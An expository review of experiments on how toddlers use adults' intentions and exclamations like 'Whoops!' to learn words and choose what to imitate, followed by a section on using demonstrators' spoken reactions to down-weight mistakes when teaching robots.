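*Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts* (Tomasello and Barton, 1994) reports four studies with 24-month-olds. In the third, an adult used an invented verb to announce what she was going to do to a toy, as in "Let's go twang it." She then performed one action on purpose and another clumsily, as if by accident. The intended action came first in one condition and second in the other.

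Tabaldo gives more detail in *Children's Use of Intentionality Cues in Verb Learning*. The toys were Big Bird and Ernie, and each of two structures, a crane and a merry-go-round, allowed both actions. The adult said "There!" after the intended action and "Woops!" or "Uh-oh!" after the accident, much as in the 1998 experiment. To test comprehension, the experimenters asked the child to perform the action named by the verb and counted only the first response. No child performed the accidental action. Children performed the intended one equally often whether it had come first or second.

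Counting only first responses could have raised the scores in the toy experiments, because it leaves out second tries. It may also help explain why these children made no mistakes, while the infants tested by Carpenter and colleagues often copied accidents. But the children were also at least six months older, and a request to "twang" a toy is more specific than an invitation to take a turn.

Tomasello and Akhtar (1995), in *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions*, write that to succeed, a child had to tell the accident from the intended action and know that an adult who announces an action is talking about something she will do on purpose. The child could not rely on a rule that verbs refer to intended actions, because "spill" and "drop" often refer to accidents. If the adult had bumped the toy and said "Oh no, I twanged it!", the child should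 have concluded that "twang" referred to the accident.

### The search for the gazzer

In the fourth study, the adult said "Let's find the gazzer" and looked through five objects that had no familiar names. In one condition she found the right object immediately. In another she first picked up two others and rejected them with obvious disappointment. She greeted the right one with glee, but never named it or said anything else about it. Children learned the word equally well in both conditions.

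Psychologists have suggested that toddlers narrow down the meaning of a new word with built-in assumptions, for example that it refers to a whole object or to something they have no name for yet. Those assumptions could not have helped here, because all five objects fitted them. Tomasello (1997) argues in *The Pragmatics of Word Learning* that such experiments show these assumptions are not enough for learning words, but do not show that children can do without them.

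The children also didn't need to know in advance what the adult would do or find. Tomasello and Barton found this in their first two studies by comparing children who knew what to expect from a familiar routine with children who did not.

In *Eighteen-month-old children learn words in non-ostensive contexts*, Tomasello, Strosberg and Akhtar (1996) repeated the search with 48 children aged 18 months. This time the adult rejected only one object before finding the gazzer. The children again learned the word just as well as when she found it immediately.

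In a second experiment, with 60 children of the same age, the adult first played several rounds of a finding game in which one of the new objects was always in a toy barn. Then she said "Let's find the toma" and went to the barn. For one group of children, the barn was locked and she never found the object. These children did not see it again until they had to pick it out from the others, but they learned its name as well as children who had watched her find it.

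In both experiments, "as well as" means only that the researchers found no clear difference. Because the children were divided between conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate disadvantage after a rejected object or a locked door. The more important finding is that 18-month-olds could learn the words under these conditions at all.

These tests also demand different things of a child than the toy experiments do. He has to remember the new word while the adult handles the wrong objects, and then match it to the right one. But he doesn't have to resist pulling a lever, and the rejected object should be no more tempting than the others. If he chooses correctly, this is some evidence that younger toddlers who copy accidents may notice what the adult meant but fail to hold back. The twanging test is less helpful here, because the child still has to perform one action rather than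 the other.

### What the order of events rules out

A child could choose correctly in some of these tests by following a simple rule. The table shows what a child following each rule would choose, assuming the adult sounded more pleased after an intended action than after an accident.

| The child attaches the word to... | Twanging, accident first | Twanging, accident second | Search with rejected objects | Locked barn |
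|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next thing that happens | Accident | Intended action | Rejected object | No object appears |
| The last thing that happens | Intended action | Accident | Wanted object | No object appears |
| Whatever the adult seems pleased about | Intended action | Intended action | Wanted object | No object appears |
| What the adult said she would do or find | Intended action | Intended action | Wanted object | Object usually in the barn |

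The two orders serve the same purpose here as in the 1998 experiment. A child who attached "twang" to the next event, or to the last one, would choose the accident half the time, and no child ever chose it.

The search alone is less conclusive, because the adult stops when she finds what she is looking for. A child who just remembered the last object the adult picked up would be right, however many she had rejected first. The search does rule out the next-event rule, in which the child links a word to whatever comes right after it. That is the more natural mistake for a child who usually hears a word just before seeing what it refers to.

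Order doesn't rule out the third rule, which is the valence explanation applied to words. The adult was pleased with the right object and disappointed with the wrong ones, so a child could attach the word to whatever pleased the adult without knowing what she had been looking for.

### Pleasure, attention and memory

The locked barn is the best evidence against the valence explanation, because the adult had no success to be pleased about after she said "toma". *Two-year-olds learn words for absent objects and actions* (Akhtar and Tomasello, 1996) used the same idea with a verb. The 24-month-olds first learned which actions went with which characters and props, such as launching Ernie from a catapult. The adult then said "Let's meek Ernie" and took out the prop, but couldn't find Ernie, so she did nothing with it. When the experimenter later asked the children to "meek" a new character, they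 did what the adult had been unable to do with Ernie.

Tomasello, Strosberg and Akhtar concluded that children learn words by actively trying to understand what adults are doing, not by passive association. But association could still play a part. When the adult walks to the barn, a child may think of the object that is usually inside and associate it with the word he has just heard. Likewise, the catapult may remind him of launching Ernie. In either case, he would choose correctly from memory, without considering what the adult wanted.

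An experimenter could test this by having the adult go to the barn for an unrelated reason. The adult might say "Let's find the toma", drop her pencil, and walk to the barn to pick it up before searching somewhere else. A child who relied on the reminder should still think the toma was the object in the barn, while one who followed the adult's intention should not.

Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, made a similar objection to a different experiment, in which two-year-olds played with four nameless objects and an adult joined in with only three of them. When she later looked towards all four and exclaimed "There's a modi!", the children took the modi to be the object that was new to her. One explanation is that they knew which object she hadn't seen, and that people get excited about new things. Samuelson and Smith, who tested 48 children aged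 18 to 28 months, argued that ordinary memory and attention were enough to explain this. On their account, a change in the situation makes one object stand out, and the child attaches the word to that object.

Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues (2004), in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent*, tested the two explanations against each other with 72 two-year-olds. If attention is enough, any change that makes an object stand out should help a child learn its name, but if children work out what the speaker means, the change should help only when it seems relevant to what she is trying to communicate. The results supported the second prediction.

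That reply makes it less likely that attention alone explains word learning, but it doesn't settle what happened in the twanging study. Tabaldo points out that children may attach the verb to intended actions because these are more noticeable than accidents. But a clumsy movement followed by "Woops!" can also attract plenty of attention, so intended actions may not be more noticeable.

A more basic difficulty is that the infants in the 1998 study preferred to copy intended actions even though nobody had named those actions. A two-year-old who has forgotten what "twang" means might therefore perform the intended action anyway, and this selective imitation would look like word learning.

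Tomasello and Akhtar included a suitable control in their own 1995 experiments. In the first, 36 children with an average age of about 27 months watched an adult drop an unfamiliar object down a chute or launch it into the air. Some heard her exclaim "Modi!", and others heard only "Watch this!" The experimenter then asked all of them to "show me modi", so the second group showed what children would do when the word meant nothing to them. The same control in the twanging study would show how much the verb added to the children's existing preference.

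These experiments also showed that children use the situation to decide whether a word refers to an object or an action. In the first experiment, children who had already played with the object but had not seen the action thought "modi" meant the action, while those who knew the action but not the object thought it meant the object. They could have been attending to whatever was new. In the second experiment, however, the adult sometimes prepared the apparatus in a way that showed she wanted the child to perform the action. Children who saw this preparation thought the word meant the action, and the other children thought it meant the object.

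### Films of the same action

Tabaldo, then a student at the University of Oregon, tried to repeat the verb-learning result with films. The experimenter told two-year-olds, "Watch, she's going to blick it!", and showed a short film of a woman's hands doing an action. A second film showed the same action with a different object. In one film the woman said something like "There!" afterwards, and in the other something like "Oops". The child then had to point to the screen where she had been "blicking".

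The eight children in this pilot study averaged 50 percent correct, the same as guessing, with a failure to point counted as an error. When they pointed, they chose the intended action 16 times out of 28, or 57 percent, which is still well within the range expected from guessing. They chose the second film 22 times, whichever action it showed, perhaps because they had just watched it.

This is very weak evidence against the 1994 result. Eight children are too few, and the question was flawed. In one pair of films, the woman ripped a magazine and then a piece of fabric. If "blicking" means ripping, she blicked in both, even though one rip was accidental, so a child who had learned the verb could have pointed to either screen. Tomasello and Barton avoided this problem by making the intended and accidental movements different actions.

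### Doing something and talking about it

An adult can intend an action without intending to talk about it. In *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds*, Pomiechowska and Csibra (2022) found that infants linked a new word to an object an adult had pointed at, but not to one she had grasped for her own purposes. They did link the word to a grasped object when she made it clear that she was communicating with them. Pomiechowska and Csibra suggest that infants' understanding of actions may help them learn words.

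A child therefore has to work out both what the adult is trying to do and what she is trying to tell him. In the twanging and searching tasks, her announcement connects the two, because she says she will do or find what she is naming. *How toddlers learn verbs* (2015) describes a theory in which children learning verbs rely first on what they can see and hear, then on social information and later on language. If this theory is right, younger toddlers should have more trouble whenever the most striking event is not the one the adult is talking about.

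Understanding intentions may matter especially for the vocabulary of some autistic children. Parish-Morris, Hennon and colleagues (2007), in *Children With Autism Illuminate the Role of Social Intention in Word Learning*, compared 17 autistic children, about five years old on average, with two groups of younger typically developing children, one matched on language and the other on mental age. In the autistic group, but not in the typical groups, success on tests of intention predicted vocabulary better than any other measure. One explanation is that autistic children who have trouble with intentions learn fewer words from everyday conversation. But the autistic children also varied more, which makes a relation between two abilities easier to detect. Understanding intentions may matter just as much for typical children's vocabulary, but be harder to detect if they all understand intentions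 about equally well.

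## Jokes, and older children who copy mistakes

People sometimes do the wrong thing on purpose. A father who puts a boot on his hand and laughs means to put it there, although he knows boots go on feet. In the toy experiments, neither part of the toy was the right one until the adult spoke, but a two-year-old already knows where a boot goes. To copy his father, he has to do something he knows is wrong.

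### A hat over the eyes

In *Do the wrong thing*, Hoicka and Gattis (2008) studied children aged 19 to 36 months. *Little comedians* (2008), a short summary of the study, explains that the children first copied ordinary actions, such as stirring a spoon in a cup. The experimenter then made obvious jokes, such as putting a boot on her hand and laughing, and obvious mistakes, such as leaving the lid of a sugar jar crooked and saying "Oops!" Children of all ages in the study copied the jokes and corrected the mistakes.

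They could have done this without listening, because a boot on a hand looks nothing like a crooked lid. The experimenter then used actions that could be either a joke or a mistake, such as pulling a hat down over her eyes or brushing her teeth with the wrong end of the brush. She laughed after half of these and said "Oops!" after the other half. *Humour and intention understanding in 18- to 36-month-old toddlers* (Hoicka, 2006) reports that, in the same design, children aged 25 to 30 months and 31 to 36 months copied the actions followed by laughter and corrected those followed by "Oops!" Children under 25 months responded much the same way to both.

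This is a stricter test than comparing "There!" with "Whoops!" because both actions are wrong and only one is intended. A child who always does what is normal would put the hat on properly whether the adult laughed or said "Oops!", and one who copies anything surprising would cover his eyes in both cases.

After hearing an unhappy voice, toddlers put the hat on their heads, as the adult was presumably trying to do. If the voice merely discouraged them, we would expect them to leave the hat alone. But toddlers may put hats on their heads whatever they have just seen, so the clearest evidence that they are correcting a mistake is that the older children did it more after "Oops!" than after laughter.

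The test doesn't rule out the valence explanation, since laughter is pleasant and "Oops!" is not. A child may also copy the action to make the adult laugh again.

Children under 25 months failed here, although infants of 14 to 18 months had copied selectively in Cardiff. The hat task is harder in one way, because a toddler has to set aside what he knows about hats to copy the joke. He also has to recognise laughter as a sign that somebody did the wrong thing deliberately, whereas "There!" accompanies an action he has no reason to doubt.

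### Jokes without an unhappy voice

Younger infants can tell some pleasant voices apart. In *Fifteen-month-old infants match vocal cues to intentional actions* (Hoicka and Wang, 2011), an actor made either a humorous sound or a sweet one, "Awww", and then did something humorous or sweet. A sweet action was stroking a toy cat, and a humorous one was stroking her own head with the cat. The infants looked longer when the action did not match the voice.

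The infants noticed the mismatch only when the same person made the sound and performed the action. If they had only learned that laughter and silly actions go together, they might also have noticed it when one person made the sound and another acted. Perhaps they took the voice as a sign of what that person was about to do, though two people may also have been harder to follow. But both of the actor's actions were intentional, so the experiment doesn't show that 15-month-olds can tell a pleasant accident from a pleasant intended action.

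Hoicka and Akhtar (2011) used a copying task without the unhappy voice in *Preschoolers Joke with Jokers, but Correct Foreigners*. They tested 106 children aged about 30 and 36 months. An experimenter asked a second adult for one of two familiar objects, such as a car. The second adult handed over the other one, such as a book, and then either laughed, or smiled and said "There!" In another task, she gave familiar objects silly names, calling a duck a "boody doody". The children then had a turn with the same objects and with new ones.

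Children who had heard laughter were more likely to do the wrong thing themselves. The odds of handing over the wrong object were 2.35 times as high as after "There!", and the odds of using a wrong name were 3.7 times as high. If a child handed over the wrong object on 20 percent of turns after "There!", an odds ratio of 2.35 would raise that to 37 percent after laughter. The difference extended to the new objects, so the children were not just repeating what they had seen. Children who heard an English-speaking joker produced 110 wrong names, such as "goojooboojoo" for a cup, and none were identical to hers.

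In this experiment, children copied less after "There!" than after laughter, even though "There!" had marked the action to copy in the 1998 study. The children could see that a book was not a car, even when the adult sounded satisfied.

Hoicka and Akhtar conclude that preschoolers respond to intentions, not only to feelings. They acknowledge that laughter is more intense than a smile and a word, so children might have followed the stronger emotion. A bigger problem is that in the English joking group, the experimenter said before the task that they would make some jokes and that the child and the other adult could "be silly". Children of this age can understand this invitation, so the laughter may have added little.

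In some groups the second adult spoke French or Italian, and those children were more likely to do the right thing. Hoicka and Akhtar suggest the children thought she meant to use the right word but did not know it. If so, they treated her error much as younger children treat a failed attempt.

At home, tone of voice may not be a very clear guide to whether a parent is joking or marking an accident. Hoicka and Gattis later found that parents tend to joke in a rising tone, which makes the joke sound questionable. The Cardiff experimenter's voice also tended to rise when she marked an accident. A toddler would then need the words, the laughter or the situation to tell the two apart.

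### Steps that do nothing

Preschoolers copy many actions that are not jokes and serve no apparent purpose. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, define over-imitation as copying actions that a person can see are unnecessary for the goal. In the experiment that started this research, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, including some useless steps. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which was sensible because they could not see how it worked. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps, but the children still copied them.

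Toddlers copy unnecessary actions, or over-imitate, much less than older children do. In *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) showed 42 children aged 18 to 30 months two actions on a toy that dispensed stickers, only the second of which was necessary. The toddlers included the first action 12 percent of the times they got a sticker, compared with 67 percent for three- to five-year-olds in another study with the same task. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* also reports low rates among the Montreal infants who took the failed-attempt test. Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) note that over-imitation increases with age, although one might expect children to become more efficient.

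Part of the increase in over-imitation may come from a growing ability to manage two steps in one turn. In the mathematical model that best fit the choices of Tecwyn and colleagues' toddlers, the toddlers strongly expected a single action to be enough. Older children did not seem to share this expectation. But difficulty with two steps can't explain why over-imitation kept increasing between the ages of five and eight in one study that Hoehl and colleagues describe. Those children were old enough to manage two steps, and the ones who copied a useless step were more likely to call it silly afterwards.

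### A useless step and a useful accident

Gardiner, who published some of this work with Greif and Bjorklund in 2011, tested how children aged two to five respond when a useless step is also a mistake. The children watched an adult get a toy out of a container. She did something useless along the way and said either "There!" or "Whoops! I didn't mean to do that!"

The three-, four- and five-year-olds copied the useless action less often when the adult did it by accident than when she did it on purpose. The difference held over three attempts after a single demonstration. Gardiner concluded that the children used the adult's intentions to work out what made the container open. They also copied more useless actions when nobody had told them beforehand that the goal was to get the toy out, as we would expect if they used the goal to decide which steps mattered.

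The two-year-olds showed no such difference. They may not have used the adult's words to decide what to copy. Or they may have copied few useless actions to begin with, as Tecwyn and colleagues' toddlers did, which would have left little copying for "Whoops!" to reduce.

The accident in these demonstrations was useless, so a child lost nothing by leaving it out. *Beyond irrelevant actions* (2014) tested three- to five-year-olds with an accident that was a necessary step. The children relied on their own understanding of how the toy worked, rather than the adult's intentions, when it was transparent, but followed her intentions when it was opaque, even though she had been wrong about what mattered.

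If a preschooler can see a rod connecting the lever to the light on the toy with the handle and the lever, he has good reason to push the lever, whatever the adult said when she bumped it. When the mechanism is hidden, her "Whoops!" is some of the best evidence he has. The toys in the 1998 experiment hid their mechanisms completely, so the adult's words had about as much influence as they could have.

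### Why children copy useless steps

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for over-imitation, but Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) point out that these mostly predict the same copying. Most of them also predict that children will leave out a step followed by "Whoops!", so testing such a step would not separate them well. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Why the child copies a useless step | What he should do after "Whoops!" | What else should reduce copying |
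|---|---|---|
| He believes the step matters | Leave it out, because a knowledgeable adult would have done a necessary step on purpose | Seeing that the step can't affect the result |
| He wants to belong or be liked | Unclear: he could copy everything she did, or only what she wanted to do | The adult leaving the room |
| He thinks this is how people do it | Leave it out, because a mistake is a departure from the proper way | Learning that there is no proper way |
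| He trusts her as a teacher | Leave it out, because she did not choose to show it to him | The adult not teaching him |

Gardiner's result counts against the second explanation only if the child is trying to resemble the adult in every detail. A child who wants the adult to like him has reason not to copy an action she regrets, just as toddlers avoided repeating what had made Nina angry.

An experiment by Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), which Hoehl and colleagues describe, separates the explanations better. An adult performed the useless steps on a second container. Children copied those steps when a bridge joined the second container to the one with the reward, but not when the bridge was broken. They were alone, and an experimenter had told them not to do anything silly or extra. This fits the idea that children copy a step because they think it might work. A wish to belong explains the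 result less well, because the broken bridge did not change how much they liked the adult.

Children copy even the useless steps an adult performs after she has got what she wanted, when they can no longer help. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011), children watched one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. They copied the useless steps only if the adult who had performed them stayed in the room. These children had seen that the steps were unnecessary, so confusion about the container is a poor explanation for the copying.

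The evidence linking over-imitation to a wish to belong is weaker at younger ages. In the Montreal study, a woman and a robot appeared side by side on a screen and seemed to offer the infants the same toy. Infants who reached for the woman's toy were no more likely to over-imitate. But reaching for a toy is a rough measure of wanting to belong, and the infants copied few useless steps. The same laboratory found that four-and-a-half-year-olds who over-imitate more also tend to prefer children of their own gender and ethnicity.

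*Motor synchrony, social learning and closeness in group play settings* reports an experiment that tried to make children feel closer to one adult, who moved in time with them, than to another, who moved out of time. Of 75 children, 16 copied useless steps from the first adult, 19 copied them from the second, and 40 copied none. But the children did not feel closer to the first adult, so the study could not show how closeness affects copying.

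Over and Carpenter (2013), in *The Social Side of Imitation*, argue that children copy selectively when they want to learn how to do something, and faithfully when they want to be like someone or feel pressure to conform. They give skipping accidents as an example of selective copying. On this view, the same child could leave out an accident in one setting and copy it in another, while understanding it the same way in both. This may also apply to the autistic preschoolers who copied the accidents.

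### What a teacher would leave out

The explanation based on trust in a teacher is the most exact, because psychologists have put it into a formula. In Tecwyn and colleagues' version, a child considers several hypotheses $h$ about which actions the toy needs. After seeing the adult's actions $a$ and the outcome $o$, he weighs each one by

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid a, h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(h).$$

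$P(h)$ is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and $P(o \mid a, h)$ is how likely the outcome would be if the hypothesis were true. $P(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the adult would have acted as she did if the toy worked that way, which depends on her intentions.

Suppose she pulls a handle, then pushes a lever, and a sticker comes out. For simplicity, assume she could only have used the handle, the lever, or the handle and then the lever, and that the child starts out thinking the toy is equally likely to need the handle alone, the lever alone, or both.

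| How the adult acted | Toy needs both | Toy needs only the lever | Toy needs only the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without paying attention to the toy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| On purpose, to get a sticker | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| To teach the child | Close to 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Knows the toy, but said "Whoops!" after the handle | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An adult who is not paying attention might do anything, so a child can't learn from her actions which parts matter. An adult who wants a sticker will choose something that works. She must use both the lever and the handle if the toy needs both, but if it needs only the lever, she might use it alone or add the handle. Seeing her use both therefore makes it more likely that both are necessary. A good teacher would not add a useless step, because it would mislead the child, so a step she includes on purpose almost certainly matters.

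The last row applies Tecwyn and colleagues' reasoning to a mistake, which they did not model. "Whoops!" reveals that the adult meant to use only the lever. If she knows the toy, the lever must be enough. If she doesn't, the child can't learn how the toy works from her plan, as in the first row.

Preschoolers behave roughly as the formula predicts. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (2011) reports that they were more likely to copy a whole sequence when the adult was teaching. In Tecwyn and colleagues' study, toddlers copied no more when the adult made eye contact and said "Hey, look!" than when she acted on purpose without addressing them. But each version had only about 14 toddlers, and the model of a child who recognises teaching fitted their choices almost as well as the model of one who does not. Toddlers may lack this kind of trust in teaching, or the study may have been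 too small to detect it.

### When "Whoops!" is part of the game

In play, "Whoops!" may mark the action the child is supposed to copy. Suppose an adult builds a tower, knocks it over, says "Whoops!" and grins at the child, then rebuilds it and knocks it over the same way. By the third time she is plainly doing it on purpose, and a child who carefully builds a tower and leaves it standing has missed the joke.

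The experiments with laughter suggest that children over two could understand such a game, but they did not test this, because the experimenter never said "Whoops!" while joking. Indirect evidence suggests that a playful setting matters. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which children passed useless actions on to one another more faithfully when an adult had introduced them playfully. They also suspect that most laboratory sessions feel like play, which may make children copy more than they would at home. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* similarly argues that psychologists still know little about children's over-imitation in daily life.

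Children also judge an odd action by what came before it. *Two-Year-Olds Distinguish Pretending and Joking* reports that 72 two-year-olds objected to jokes more than to pretending, but not when the adult had already been joking. A "Whoops!" might likewise lose its usual meaning once the adult has shown that she is playing.

An experimenter could test this by joking with some children for a few minutes and teaching others to build, then knocking over a tower with the same movement and the same "Whoops!" for every child. If children take "Whoops!" as a fixed instruction not to copy the action, both groups should keep their towers standing. If they use it to work out what she is doing, the children who have been joking with her should knock theirs down more often. She would also need a third group that saw the jokes but no falling tower, because children who have been laughing for a few minutes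 may knock things over anyway.

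## Using what people say during a demonstration to teach a robot

People who show a robot a task could mark their own mistakes by saying "Oops!", so nobody would have to mark them in the recordings afterwards. But the robot would have a harder job than the toddlers in the 1998 experiment, because the adult there commented on each action as soon as she had finished it, while most people comment only when they feel like it.

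In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) recorded what people said while teaching a robot two tasks. They recruited 20 students and analysed the recordings of 18, because network problems spoiled the other two. The robot was a Sawyer, a single arm with seven joints and a gripper. In one task, the student unlocked a box by pressing a button on its lid, took out a wooden object, closed the box and put the object on top. In the other, the student took a wooden knife from its holder, cut a toy banana into three pieces and put the knife back.

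Each student demonstrated both tasks by moving the robot's arm by hand and also by doing the tasks themselves in front of the cameras. They all knew the robot could watch and listen. The researchers asked only half of them to say what they were doing.

Annotators then marked when each step, remark and error began and ended. Errors included not only accidents, such as dropping an object, but also failed attempts, such as pressing too lightly with the knife, and deliberately trying a step again in a different way. Errors took up between a fifth and a quarter of the time when students moved the arm, but less than a tenth when they used their own hands, so the researchers studied errors only in the demonstrations with the arm.

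### Less talk during errors

Saran and colleagues expected people to speak more expressively when something went wrong. The table covers the time when the students were moving the robot's arm. For each kind of voice, it gives the share of time taken up by stretches that an annotator labeled with that voice. A stretch could have several labels.

| | Asked to narrate: during errors | Asked to narrate: rest of the time | Not asked: during errors | Not asked: rest of the time |
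|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent speaking | 57% | 70% | 21% | 32% |
| Words per demonstration | 37 | 178 | 8 | 72 |
| Frustrated voice | 15% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Surprised voice | 19% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary voice | 85% | 78% | 35% | 38% |

Students who narrated talked less during errors, and more quietly on average. Saran and colleagues note that people often struggled to position the robot's arm correctly, and concentrated on that instead of talking. The narrators sounded frustrated or surprised more often during errors, but with only nine people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

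The other students' speech gave a robot very few cues to their errors. On average, each demonstration contained about half a minute of errors, during which the student said about eight words and sounded no more surprised than usual. People said "oops!" and "oh oh" specifically when errors occurred, but otherwise they talked about much the same things as during the rest of the task.

### What a program could recover

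The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to decide whether a one-second clip came from an error. They used only data from the students who had narrated. They scored the classifier with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result.

| What the program received | Box task | Cutting task |
|---|---|---|
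| Nothing (random guesses) | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Computed pitch, loudness, timing and similar measures | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Video | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Annotators' labels for the voice | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Annotators' labels and video | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The high scores depend on human annotators first listening to the voice and labelling it. The annotators could also see the video, and they labelled the voice separately for each step and error they had marked, so their labels may have given the program some information about where the errors were. The measures a computer could take by itself did only a little better than guessing, and adding them to the video did not help.

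Saran and colleagues also divided the clips at random into training and test sets. Two clips from the same error, a second or two apart, could end up in different sets, so the scores don't measure how well the program would do with a speaker it wasn't trained on.

A robot that relied only on the word "oops" would also have done poorly, because Google's speech recogniser made about 59 errors per 100 words when students moved the robot's arm and 37 when they used their own hands.

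The results may also not apply to the way most people now record demonstrations. According to *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), most collections of robot demonstrations come from people steering the robot by remote control, although users find moving the arm by hand more intuitive.

### Speech in newer training data

Saran and colleagues recommended recording demonstrators' voices in future. Some newer collections do so, but they mainly use speech to identify the task or action in each recording.

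In *REASSEMBLE*, Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) had an operator steer a robot to put together and take apart a board of pegs, gears and plugs. The operator named each action aloud and pressed a key to mark the boundary between actions. A speech recogniser transcribed the names, and its mistakes, such as "the sub" for a connector called a D-SUB, were easy to correct automatically. Of the 4,551 recorded actions, 516 failed. The researchers checked the success and failure labels against the videos by hand.

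*λ₀* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, describes 500 hours of recordings of people doing everyday tasks with a camera around their necks. The team labels each recording, which lasts about 55 seconds on average, with a transcript of the spoken instructions. The recordings can include people correcting themselves, but one label for the whole recording can't show which movement a person was correcting, and a transcript leaves out their tone of voice.

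Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, describe a model that turns the sound of speech directly into robot movements, without a transcript. It could in principle respond to tone, but they built it to follow instructions. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists speech as something to add to its robot model later.

To locate mistakes in recordings, developers usually ask people to mark them afterwards. For the robot model in *π0.7* (2026), annotators marked stretches where the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object. The model receives these labels during training, so it can learn from flawed recordings without treating them as good ones. When the robot is working, its prompt includes "Mistake: false" to steer it towards the kind of movement that had no mistake label. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents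 about 16 hours of robot recordings with errors marked frame by frame.

People can also correct a robot in words. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes control when the robot is going wrong, fixes the problem and describes the correction, for example that the robot should keep a mug upright. A program turns this into a rule about when the problem arises and what to do about it. With only five to eight corrections per task, the robot's average progress through real tasks rose from 35 to 61 percent. The person is commenting on the robot's movements, though, not their own.

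Clear words don't always help, because many robot models make poor use of them. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested corrections such as telling the robot to lower its gripper further before closing it. With publicly available models, these corrections rescued fewer failed attempts than letting the robot try again.

The closest work to a robot that learns from "Whoops!" used video games. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, 2024) recorded one person playing three Atari games for ten minutes each and saying only "yes" and "no". The player said "no" mostly at rare moments, such as losing points or dying, and said it more loudly than "yes". A higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with a larger gain and a higher-pitched "no" with a worse result, though in Ms. Pac-Man this pattern was too weak to be reliable.

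Knierim and colleagues then trained a program to work out a reward function from the recordings. They encouraged it to give similar rewards to moments when the player had said the same word at a similar pitch. Programs that learned to play from these rewards did better than programs trained without the voice, averaging 663 points instead of 414 in Ms. Pac-Man and 1,781 instead of 1,235 in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, the average rose only from 679 to 704. These results are the best of three training runs with one player's voice. Because the researchers added words and pitch together, the comparison doesn't show how much the pitch contributed.

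As of December 2026, nobody seems to have trained a robot on the exclamations people make about their own mistakes while demonstrating a task.

### The chance that "Whoops!" marks an accident

Suppose a program has recognised the word "Whoops!" and knows which step it refers to. The step may still have been intended, because people sometimes say "Whoops!" when nothing has gone wrong. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it was an accident:

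$$P(A \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(W \mid A)\,P(A) + P(W \mid I)\,P(I)}.$$

$P(A)$ is the share of steps that are accidents, and $P(I)$ is the share that are intended. $P(W \mid A)$ is how often the person says "Whoops!" after an accident, and $P(W \mid I)$ is how often they say it after an intended step.

In an invented example, a person demonstrates 1,000 steps, 100 of them accidents. They say "Whoops!" after 60 percent of the accidents and 2 percent of the intended steps. The robot therefore hears it after 60 accidents and 18 intended steps, so each "Whoops!" has a 77 percent chance (60 out of 78) of marking an accident.

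Now suppose the person says "Whoops!" after 10 percent of intended steps, because they like to joke or are modest about steps that went well. The robot hears the same 60 remarks after accidents, but 90 after intended steps. The chance that a "Whoops!" followed an accident falls to 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. A robot that discarded every step followed by "Whoops!" would lose more good steps than bad ones.

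Saran and colleagues' recordings of real voices allow a rough version of the same calculation. Errors took up about 25 percent of the narrators' time. The chance that an error was under way was about 81 percent when a narrator sounded frustrated, about 63 percent when they sounded surprised, and about 26 percent when they spoke in an ordinary voice. Among the students not asked to narrate, a surprised voice raised the chance only from 20 to 23 percent, and nobody sounded frustrated. With so few people, all these figures could be quite inaccurate, but they suggest that the same tone can be far more informative from someone who is narrating.

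### Copying some steps more than others

The robot doesn't have to decide whether each step was an accident. In plain behaviour cloning, every recorded step counts equally. A designer can instead multiply each step's term by a weight:

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad w_t = 1 - P(A_t \mid \text{what the person said}).$$

In the first invented example, a step followed by "Whoops!" gets a weight of 0.23. A step followed by silence gets 0.96, because 40 of the 922 silent steps were accidents too.

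If all 1,000 steps came from the same situation, a robot that copied them equally would learn to repeat the accident 10 percent of the time. With the weights, that falls to about 6 percent, most of it from the 40 accidents the person didn't mention. Discarding every step followed by "Whoops!" would bring it down to about 4 percent, but would also throw out 18 good steps.

Weights of this kind already work with other sources of information. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses the same formula but replaces the chance of an accident with the estimated chance that an action is risky. In two simulated tasks, weighting single steps worked about as well as weighting whole recordings. *SARM* (2025), like Qin and colleagues, weights each stretch of a demonstration between 0 and 1 by how much progress it seems to make. *TOPReward* (2026) also weights by progress, and did better than plain copying on all six of its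 real-robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each.

Another approach is to look for unusual behaviour. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, collected demonstrations from five people aged 31 to 61 with no technical background, who made mistakes without being told to. Robots trained on some of these demonstrations never succeeded. The researchers' program divides each demonstration into parts, such as picking up a mug and closing a drawer, and compares each part with the same part of the demonstrations it judges to be good. It then gives the most unusual parts a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1, so the rest of a recording can still be used when one part contains a mistake.

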